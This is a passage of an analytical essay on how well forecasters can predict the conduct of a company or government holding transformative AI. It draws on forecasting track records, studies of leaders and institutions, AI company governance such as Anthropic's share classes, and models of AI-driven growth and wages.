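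An accuracy rate also means little without the base rate. On Tetlock's nuclear questions, someone who always predicted no change would have been right 92% of the time without any skill. Where researchers have published the data, the complicated models have had a modest advantage. The political scientist Christopher Achen compared several models on European Union decisions and found that a weighted average of everyone's position did about as well as anything more elaborate. In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita tested a new version of his model on European data and reported that it beat its competitors in most tests. Even if he is right, the method suits bargaining among known players over a known issue. It might help predict whether a legislature would vote for a takeover, but it is much less suited to predicting what the AI's holder would do five years later, when the AI had changed who had influence.

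### AI so far: machines and institutions

Some specific forecasts about AI are now old enough to compare with what happened. Forecasts of what the systems could do have been more accurate than forecasts of how governments would respond.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research by 2027. In February 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the less precise predictions were on course. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a well-known test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best published score at that point was about 75%. The group was grading its own work, but anyone can check numbers like these.

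Other forecasters expected too little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions, debated threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much.

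The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the forecasts from its 2022 tournament that came due by 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. Kokotajlo's group predicted faster progress than has been measured, and the institute's panels predicted slower progress, but both had the direction right.

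Forecasts about institutions are harder to grade. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government starts to nationalise the country's AI research in mid-2026 and then brings the best researchers into one collective. By December 2026 there was no public sign of this, and Chinese companies were still competing with one another. The forecast hasn't clearly failed yet, because the scenario put the decision about 15 months after publication, and at 65% of the scenario's pace it would come after 23 months, in March 2027. But a government's decision won't necessarily be delayed by the same proportion as a test score.

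Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast bears most directly on a transfer. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that the government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that the United States would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He wrote that the project might be a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, but that the government would be in charge and the researchers would move to a secure site.

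By December 2026 the mood had changed roughly as he expected. The president had a Super Intelligence Force, and six companies had signed an accord. But the project itself had not appeared, and the companies still directed their own systems.

Aschenbrenner's deadline had not passed either, so his forecast could not yet be called a failure. But it has the weakness Gordin found in "five years", because "some form of" project could cover a great deal. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools and government data, and he compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission might already count under a generous reading of the forecast, but a strict reading would require the government to direct the training of a leading model, which the mission doesn't do.

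His forecasts about hardware were more precise and have held up well. He expected the largest computing clusters to need about a gigawatt of power in 2026, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and sites of about that size were running during the year. He could extend a decade-long trend in which many companies each spent a little more than the year before. There is no such trend for seizures of AI companies, and whether one is seized could depend on a few people and on an accident or a war, as the timing of the Soviet bomb depended on Stalin. An author's accuracy about chips therefore doesn't justify equal trust in their forecasts about Congress.

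Gordin thinks today's forecasters face some of the same problems as forecasters in the 1940s. Corporate secrecy has replaced military secrecy, so people with different private information can't combine it. Forecasters also disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence. Groves's experience is another reason to be cautious about insiders' forecasts. An employee who has seen an unreleased model knows more than the public about what it can do, but she isn't necessarily better at predicting what a president would do with it.

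### AI systems as forecasters

If people are poor at such questions, AI might be better. AI forecasters have improved quickly. In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, entrants give probabilities for several dozen events over a few months, such as elections, court rulings and price changes. In the summer of 2025 the best AI entrant, from the British company Mantic, came eighth. In 2026 an AI system won.

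The Forecasting Research Institute's own test, ForecastBench, showed the same trend. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected from the rate of improvement that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Luck plays some part in winning one tournament of a few dozen questions, but it doesn't explain a steady rise on two separate tests.

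Part of the AIs' advantage is that they can read the news on every question and adjust their probabilities every day, while most people forget some questions for weeks. After a transfer, a legislature could ask an AI every morning for the chance that the holder would raise its prices or dismiss its safety staff within three months. The legislature could probably trust the answers about as much as those of good human forecasters.

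AI forecasting helps much less with questions such as whether a government that took over an AI company in 2027 would still hold elections that it could lose in 2040. The events in forecasting tournaments have plenty of precedents and resolve soon, so developers can test a system, find its mistakes and improve it. But an AI that made ten-year forecasts in 2026 can't be scored on them until 2036, and by then its developer will have replaced it many times.

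Researchers could instead train a model only on text written before, say, 1945 and have it predict the consequences of an American atomic monopoly. A bad prediction would prove little, because the model would have far less training text than a modern one. One good prediction would also be weak evidence unless the model did well on many other historical questions.

In the institute's tournament on threats to humanity, people who had been more accurate on the questions that had resolved by 2025 were neither consistently more nor less worried about the long run than the rest. This doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless over decades, since accurate forecasters could agree on a method and still disagree about AI. But nobody can yet settle the dispute about the long run by asking what the best short-term forecasters think, and the same will be true of machines if equally accurate ones give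 different answers.

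## What a holder's structure says about its conduct

The forecasters who misjudged when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb hadn't allowed for what Stalin could force a hungry country to do. But people knew in 1945 that no Soviet court, newspaper or parliament could stop him, and a forecaster who had started from that fact might have come closer to the actual date, 1949.

The best case for partial predictability rests on facts of this kind:

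1. Firms and governments respond to incentives, and to the people and rules that can stop them.
2. Outsiders can observe these incentives and checks before a transfer.
3. The incentives and checks stay roughly the same after it.
4. So outsiders can predict part of what the holder will do.

Applying this argument to a chief executive requires knowing only who can dismiss her, who supplies her money and who can refuse her orders, not what she thinks. The first premise has the most evidence behind it, most of it about governments.

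### Leaders who died in office

If checks restrain a ruler, it should matter less who the ruler is. This is hard to test because the economy often affects when countries change leaders. Voters throw out governments in recessions, and generals tend to stage coups during them. If growth then recovers, the new leader may not be the cause.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they gathered data on 1,108 national leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Illness killed 65 of them in office and accidents killed another 12. There was enough economic data to study 57 of these deaths. For each one, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average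 growth in the five years after, and asked whether the change was bigger than that country's usual ups and downs would explain.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found that individual leaders affected economic growth most in autocracies where they faced few constraints, and detected no effect in democracies. Across all countries, replacing a typical leader with one who was better by one standard deviation raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over a decade, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been.

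*National Leadership and Economic Growth* illustrates the result with China. Growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong, enough to double an economy in about 41 years. After his death in 1976 it averaged 5.9%, enough to double one in about 12 years. An observer in 1976 could have known that Mao's successor would have great freedom to change course, but not that the successor who mattered would be Deng Xiaoping, or that he would turn towards markets.

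There is better evidence for the size of the change than for its direction. In the abstract of a 2003 draft of *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken wrote that growth tended to improve substantially after an autocrat died. By 2005 they had removed that claim from the abstract but kept the claim that leaders matter. This is consistent with some of the autocrats having been disastrous and others hard to replace.

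Finding no effect in democracies doesn't prove that democratic leaders make no difference. The dead leader's own party usually supplies the replacement, and growth is only one outcome. A president could start a war or spy on her opponents without affecting growth much, and people especially want to forecast actions like these when a government has a powerful AI.

Jones and Olken also studied attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Whether a bullet hits is largely luck, so countries where the leader narrowly survived show roughly what would have happened in the other countries if the assassination had failed. Kellogg School of Management (2008) reports their finding that successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy. This supports the first premise but casts doubt on the third, because it suggests that in an autocracy even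 the rules of the political system may depend on one person staying alive.

These studies vary the person and keep the institutions the same. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used a comparison that keeps the person the same and varies the institutions. Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, with a parliament and ministers he couldn't ignore. During his reign Belgium extended the vote to all adult men and restricted child labour. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo, where nobody could overrule him. His agents forced people to gather rubber by taking hostages, flogging and killing, and millions probably died. Distance and racism account for some of the contrast, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checks on his power. But anyone who predicted his conduct in the Congo from his record in Belgium would have been badly wrong.

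### The same windfall, different results

Much of the income from a transformative AI would go to whoever controlled it, as with an oilfield. Oil and minerals have enriched Norway and Botswana but done little for Nigeria and Sierra Leone. In 2006 the economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik proposed an explanation in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*. Ambitious people can make a living by producing things or by grabbing a share of the windfall through bribery, extortion or political connections. If courts and officials make grabbing unprofitable, everyone produces and the windfall is a pure gain, but otherwise people leave useful work to pursue a share of it.

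Invented numbers show how a gift can make a country poorer. Suppose 100 entrepreneurs each earn 1 from production, for a national income of 100. Producers are one another's customers, so if only p of them produce, each earns p/100. Now the country finds oil worth 10, and anyone who stops producing can fight for an equal share of it. People switch until grabbing pays no better than producing:

10 / (100 − p) = p / 100

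If everyone in the country starts as a producer, the switching stops at about p = 89. Each producer and each grabber then earns 0.89, so national income is 89. With strong institutions, it would have been 110.

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik checked the idea on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They rated each country's institutions from 0 to 1, using measures such as the rule of law, corruption and the risk that the state would seize property. Their estimate was

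effect of resources on yearly growth = −14.3 + 15.4 × quality of institutions

for each unit of resource exports as a share of national income. If those exports are larger by a tenth of national income, a country with a rating of 0.5 grows about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly, and one with a perfect rating grows 0.1 points faster. The curse disappears at a rating of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached.

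This estimate is less certain than it looks. The ratings date from the early 1980s, well into the period, so strong growth may have produced good institutions as well as resulted from them. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued in 2008 that a high share of resources in exports is often a symptom of a weak economy, because a country with little industry has little else to sell. When they measured resources differently, they found no resource curse.

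Botswana raises a different difficulty, with the second premise. At independence in 1966 it was one of the poorest countries in the world, with few graduates and hardly any paved roads, and then it found diamonds. Economists now credit its success partly to old tribal assemblies in which ordinary men could criticise a chief. Few forecasters in 1966 would have thought to look at those assemblies. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and count a formal protection that has no effect. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, but the government allowed neither.

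### Why weak checks widen the range

If leaders differ, and matter more when unchecked, then countries without checks should differ more from one another. Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found this pattern in growth rates in 2002, with more variation among autocracies than among democracies. South Korea under Park Chung-hee and Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko were both dictatorships, but South Korea became an industrial power while Zaire collapsed. Some of the variation may come from false statistics. Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, which would make the differences between them look larger than they are.

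The reasoning can be put in a formula. Let s be the spread (the standard deviation) of outcomes due to everything except the leader, d the spread due to differences between leaders, and w the share of a leader's wishes that gets past the checks. If these influences are independent,

total spread = √(s² + w²d²)

If s is 2 percentage points of growth and d is 1.5, following the estimate from leaders' deaths, the total spread is 2.0 with strong checks (w = 0.2) and 2.5 with none (w = 1). The difference is modest because most of what happens to a country has little to do with its ruler. If a powerful AI lets a leader do four times as much good or harm, d rises to 6, and the spread becomes 2.3 with strong checks and 6.3 without them. These figures are invented, but under the formula, the forecast always depends more on checks as the tool becomes more powerful.

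The spread of outcomes doesn't determine their average. Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run, which suggests that checks also improve the average outcome. Someone who rejected that estimate could still accept the formula and forecast the same average outcome for checked and unchecked holders, with much more uncertainty about the unchecked one.

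The same pattern appears in companies. A 2005 study by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira found that, among large American firms in the 1990s, share returns varied more where the chief executive had more power over decisions. This matters because several leading AI companies have given their founders unusual power.

### Who can overrule whom in a company

In an ordinary American company, the staff take orders from the chief executive, the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the board. Courts can review the conduct of all of them, but judges in Delaware, where most large companies are incorporated, generally refuse to second-guess an honest business decision. When OpenAI's staff forced their board to take Sam Altman back, they used a power outside this chain of authority.

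Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares that separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other insiders | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
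| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

In November investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's Class A shares (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The shares gave them very little control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus, which states that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

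If the founders can't reach a majority, the controlling share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shares, many of which the founders also own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote, so when all seven agree they control about 61%. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company and have pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling share.

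The trust is the main check on them. It chooses a majority of the board, and its members, up to five people, have no financial stake in the company. One of them is Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei itself. It would have to appoint directors who were willing to. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

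The right to appoint most of a board can also fall short of control in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the company's board in early October. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was empty. The two Amodeis and an investors' representative could therefore tie a vote against the trust's three directors, and the chief executive broke ties. The trust could have ended this by filling the seat, so the weakness may have been temporary. Still, a forecaster who had read only that the trust appointed the majority would have been misled.

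The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't read exactly how someone could dissolve the trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not much like a safety body.

Courts constrain Anthropic less than its legal form might suggest. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a person who lost their job to Claude could not. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

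A hostile takeover of Anthropic is very unlikely while the Class F share exists, and impatient shareholders won't be able to force the company to release a model. The founders' choices are harder to predict, and the outcome depends more on them without a check from shareholders, much as it would with an autocrat. Seven people who need a majority are less erratic than one, but these seven have worked together for years and may well make the same mistake.

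The forecasts also apply only until the Class F share lapses, which happens once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Nobody knows whether that will be in five years or thirty. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still choose most of the directors, and thezvi expects it to run the company from then on.

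### What became of the promises

Companies also say what they will do. When OpenAI first took outside investment in 2019, it capped those investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the charity that controlled the company. OpenAI presented the cap as the way to raise billions of dollars without letting a few investors own the gains from artificial general intelligence.

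*The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. In December 2024 the company proposed to drop the cap and end the charity's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had to agree, and after talks with them OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the cap and left the charity with 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

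A prediction based on the 2019 announcement would have been wrong about the cap. Asking who wanted the cap removed, and who could prevent that, would have led to a better one. OpenAI needed enormous sums for computing, and its investor SoftBank had reserved the right to invest much less if the restructuring failed. Nobody outside the company strongly opposed removing the cap, but two state officials fought to preserve the charity's control, which survived.

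Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, but thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company won't do so alone. Competition was the obvious pressure on the 2023 promise from the start, and no outsider had the power to enforce that promise.

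In both cases, incentives predicted the company's conduct better than its announcements did, but the sample is biased. People write about the promises companies break, and nobody has counted the ones they keep. There is also a counterexample from the week Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The company was refusing to let the American military use Claude for two purposes it had ruled out, which put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and a good deal of other business.

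Incentives may explain Anthropic's refusal too, since its staff and customers might have left if it had given in. But incentives would have explained giving in equally well, so they don't predict either choice. The first premise is useful only to a forecaster who writes down in advance which incentives she expects to prevail.

Finances seem to be the safest part of a holder's structure to rely on when predicting its conduct. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so at that rate the leases would take more than nine years of revenue to cover. A company with such bills has to keep selling something very widely. It may hold back its best model for a few months, but it can't easily afford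 to hold back all its models.

### Firm or government

The two kinds of holder differ in who can stop them. The table compares Anthropic after its flotation with the US federal government.

| | Anthropic | The US government |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the person in charge | A majority of the board, at any time | Voters every four years; Congress by impeachment, which needs two-thirds of the Senate |
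| What most owners or citizens can do | Sell their shares | Vote, and vote again two years later for Congress |
| What courts do | Enforce contracts and criminal law; mostly defer on strategy | Strike down unlawful orders, and rely on officials to obey |
| How people escape its decisions | Change supplier or employer | Leave the country |
| What foreigners can do | Refuse to buy; regulate it at home | Negotiate, retaliate |

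Company governance is meant to stop managers from cheating or neglecting the owners. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that nobody designed it for political power. A board has no opposition party, and it doesn't have to publish its debates. If an AI let a company decide who in a country could work or be heard, the people affected would have no vote in the company unless they owned shares.

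The East India Company's history supports the argument. In 1765 this British trading firm gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which made it the government of tens of millions of people, but it answered to shareholders in London. During the famine of 1769 and 1770, it kept collecting taxes and raised its dividend while millions probably died. Parliament began to restrain the company in 1773, and the Crown took over its rule of India in 1858.

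The opposing argument is that coercion is a routine part of governing. A company can refuse to serve you, but as a rule it can't imprison you, conscript you or take your house, and it usually has to ask a state to do such things. The East India Company did its worst once it had an army and could tax, and it got the right to tax from the Mughal emperor. Governments carried out the largest mass killings of the twentieth century. A state that acquired a transformative AI would already have coercive powers that a company would have to build or borrow.

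These arguments conflict partly because they concern different companies and states. Denmark would be a safer holder than the East India Company, and Anthropic would be safer than North Korea. The evidence on leaders and windfalls suggests that whether the holder is a firm or a government matters less to a forecast than how many independent people can block its decisions. By that measure, a well-functioning democracy does better than a company that seven founders control, but a government whose president ignored the courts might not.

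A company's bad choices are easier to escape while it has competitors, so a forecast of its conduct should rest mostly on whether it has any. A forecast for a government should rest on whether it can still lose an election or a court case. Either condition can change within a few years, so a comparison made in 2026 could be out of date by the time a transfer took place.

### How Washington treated a system it didn't own

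Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how one government behaved when it wanted to use an AI it didn't own. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, and to bar it from military supply chains as a security risk. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is indispensable and the second that it is dangerous.

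On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth then issued designations against Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, as askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* recounts. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and in late March a federal judge in California suspended the measures before her. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a final ruling from the same court on 27 August that the designation challenged there was unlawful retaliation. The rest of the litigation had apparently not ended by October.

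A forecaster who reasoned from structure would have predicted much of this. The Pentagon disliked a supplier having a veto, as armies generally do, and used the strongest measures it had short of taking over the company. A rival took the business. A court intervened within a month, about as quickly as judges had responded to Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Details such as which threat Hegseth would carry out would have been harder to predict, because they depended on a few people acting in a hurry.

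The suspension of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, involved a narrower power. Suspending a model only affects whether people can use it, so this power is much closer to a licensing veto than to nationalisation.

Neither episode shows what the government would do with its own AI, because in both the company could still sue, had other customers, and employed staff whom Washington needed. But the dispute is some evidence about intentions. Officials who fought for months to remove two limits on surveillance and weapons would probably not write the same limits into a system they owned, unless Congress or a court made them.

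### Every past holder needed people

The most serious objection is to the third premise. All this evidence comes from holders that depended on other people. Mao needed peasants to grow food and soldiers to obey him. Leopold needed taxpayers in Belgium and overseers in the Congo. OpenAI's board gave way because it couldn't run the company without its staff. Incentives and checks restrained these holders largely because someone could withhold something they wanted. An AI that did most work, and some of the policing, would weaken that restraint. Past patterns may then stop predicting conduct for the reason Lucas gave, that people acted as they did under conditions that no longer hold.

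Oil states come closest to a test, since their rulers can live off exports and tax their citizens lightly. Several, including Saudi Arabia, have stayed autocratic at incomes where most other countries have become democracies. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Rulers of oil states still need soldiers and clerks, so neither example covers a holder of AI that could do without them.

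The objection weakens some forecasts more than others, depending on what each check on the holder requires. Strikes and boycotts work only while the holder needs workers and customers. The founders' 50.1% of Anthropic's votes is a check only if a court will enforce the company's charter and officials will carry out the court's orders. A rival state's missiles are a check that doesn't depend on the holder needing anyone. A forecaster could examine each check on a particular holder this way and exclude those the AI would remove.

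In the first year after a transfer, a holder would still need engineers, chip factories in Taiwan, electricity companies and lenders, so the past conduct of firms and governments seems a fair guide to how it would behave. How long that remains true depends on how quickly AI replaces the people it relies on, which is one of the things forecasters disagree about most.

The evidence still supports one forecast, though it requires extrapolating far beyond the data. If weaker checks make outcomes depend more on individuals, a holder that needed nobody else should be harder to predict than any autocrat in the data. The objection is therefore a reason to forecast a very wide range of possible conduct instead of predicting precisely what such a holder would do.

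## Effects on growth, wages and ownership

Economists have models of what happens when machines replace workers, but most leave out who owns the machines. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé 2022) lists a single superintelligent AI dominating the planet among the topics economists had neglected. The models still imply limits that apply to any firm or government holding the AI. It can't hand out more than the economy produces, and it can't make the economy grow much without first building machines and power stations.

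### Why growth might speed up

In an ordinary economy, a shortage of workers limits growth. A firm that gives each accountant a second computer gains less than it did from the first, and almost nothing from a third. But if an AI can do the accountant's job, a firm that buys more chips has in effect hired more accountants, and it can spend the added income on still more chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls this an automation feedback loop. AI that did research would strengthen the loop by designing better chips and software, so each dollar would buy more work.

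Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines can eventually do every task. They assume that a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and loses 10 cents of its value to wear. Once people's own work is a negligible part of output, their model implies

growth = 0.5 × share of output reinvested − 0.1

In the model, people choose to reinvest 56% of output, so growth is 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.1 = 18% a year, and the economy doubles about every four years. Rich countries now invest between a fifth and a quarter of their output, and at a quarter the same formula gives growth of only 2.5% a year. The growth rate therefore depends partly on how much the owners of the machines reinvest, and a dominant owner could make much of that decision alone.

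In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider even faster growth in world output, of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's normal rate. They see about even odds of widespread automation and then such growth by the end of the century, but warn that the models behind this estimate have never been tested under such conditions. In Korinek and Suh's formula, 30% growth would require people to reinvest 80% of output, unless AI research made the machines more productive.

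### Why bottlenecks might slow it down

A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while a factory now makes a shirt with far less labour. Barbers' pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would leave for better-paid work, so haircuts have become more expensive relative to shirts. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. If AI made most work nearly free, the work it couldn't do would take up a growing share of spending and limit the output of everything that depended on it.

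How much this matters depends on how many tasks remain. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, if machines can do a share *a* of all tasks, even an unlimited number of machines can raise output to at most

1 / (1 − a)²

times what people would produce with no machines at all. If machines can do half of all tasks, the limit is 4 times. If they can do 90%, it is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong against anyone who expects explosive growth from automating half the economy, and much weaker against someone who expects AI to do nearly everything.

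The argument that bottlenecks limit growth remains strong if the bottleneck is time. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of clinical trials. An AI that did the laboratory work in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to six, and a better AI would not reduce it further unless regulators accepted shorter trials.

Workers gain from some bottlenecks. In Korinek and Suh's model, if machines multiply while some tasks still require people, employers compete for workers, and nearly all income can go to wages. A shortage of land, minerals or energy has the opposite effect. Korinek and Suh took a scenario in which automation continues at its usual pace and added a fixed resource whose owners receive 10% of income. Wages peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years workers were no longer scarce enough to earn more than the machines that could replace them.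 A firm or government that controlled the AI and also owned the mines or power stations would then collect income that might otherwise have gone to workers.

### Why the forecasts differ

The best-known low forecast is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that within ten years AI would affect tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Potlogea and Ho note that even with the extra investment this would bring, he forecast that AI would raise American output by less than 2% over ten years.

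His arithmetic is sound, but his inputs came from experiments with early chatbots, so his figure now mainly reflects what AI could do in 2023. He also left out any effect of AI on research. If AI affected half the economy and halved costs there, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that faster growth had already begun. He reasoned that if machines were on course to replace people, productivity growth should be accelerating, capital should be taking a rising share of income, and computers and software should be a growing part of that capital. Most of his tests did not find these signs. A few trends, including capital's share, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that any acceleration would be many decades away. His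 data ended before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so his results are weak evidence about today's systems, but anyone can repeat the tests with newer data.

Epoch AI's growth model, which *GATE* (2025) describes, produces some of the highest growth figures. It links spending on chips and research to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, picked out its default forecast of 23% growth in world output in 2027. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as predictions. In the default version, the world immediately invests 20% of its output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, whereas five of the largest American technology companies together invested about $450 billion in 2025.

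The model also assumes that AI can replace people at every task without needing robots. It in effect treats everything people buy as a single product, so plentiful, cheap software can make up for a shortage of nurses. This removes much of Baumol's effect. But the model also leaves out discoveries outside computing, which would make growth faster.

RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the years 2025 to 2045 and found that AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points. Like Epoch, it presented this as a scenario.

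The newest large survey suggests that economists expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

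| Source | Growth | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth over ten years | AI affects few tasks, saves a little on each and does no research |
| Economists in the survey, all things considered | 2.5% a year in the late 2040s | AI improves a good deal, but firms adopt it slowly |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% a year in the late 2040s | AI is extremely capable, but adoption and building take decades |
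| AI professionals, rapid scenario | 5.3% a year in the late 2040s | The same AI, with larger effects |
| RAND | 3.8 percentage points of extra growth, 2025 to 2045 | AI agents work without supervision |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year after full automation | No task needs a person, and people reinvest over half of output |
| *GATE*, default version | 23% in 2027 | AI can replace people at every task, and investment jumps at once |

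Many of the surveyed economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. They were also much less certain about the rapid scenario than these medians suggest, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% annual growth in the late 2040s.

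The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues found the opposite for the long run. Even when they told all the forecasters to assume the same capable AI, the forecasts varied widely, and this variation explained more of the disagreement than differing views about AI's progress did. If Karger and colleagues are right, a legislature that waits to see how capable AI becomes will still find economists disagreeing about its effects.

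Employment figures are also inconclusive so far. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in 2025 a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI. Wages in exposed American industries haven't fallen, but that doesn't rule out a later collapse. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year path to full automation, wages rise at first and then collapse.

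### How output can triple without a pay rise

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60% and owners 40%. AI then triples output to 300, while the workers' share falls to 20%. Workers still receive 60, but owners' income rises from 40 to 240. A correct forecast that output would triple would not have been enough to predict workers' pay, because pay also depends on their share of output. They would have received 180 if their share had stayed at 60%, or 30 if it had fallen to 10%.

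The total also doesn't show how the 60 is divided among workers. They might all earn what they earned before, or half of them might lose their jobs while the other half earn twice as much. When Korinek and Suh allowed for differences in skill in their model, a shrinking group of "superstars" earned ever-higher wages while most workers became worse off.

The economists in the survey expect a milder version. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, their forecasts imply an American economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion otherwise. They expect labour's share of income to be 45% in the rapid scenario and 50% otherwise. These figures imply that rapid progress would raise total wages by about 13%, to $24.6 trillion, and all other income, mostly owners', by about 38%, to $30.1 trillion.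 The survey also suggests that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from about 62% to 55%.

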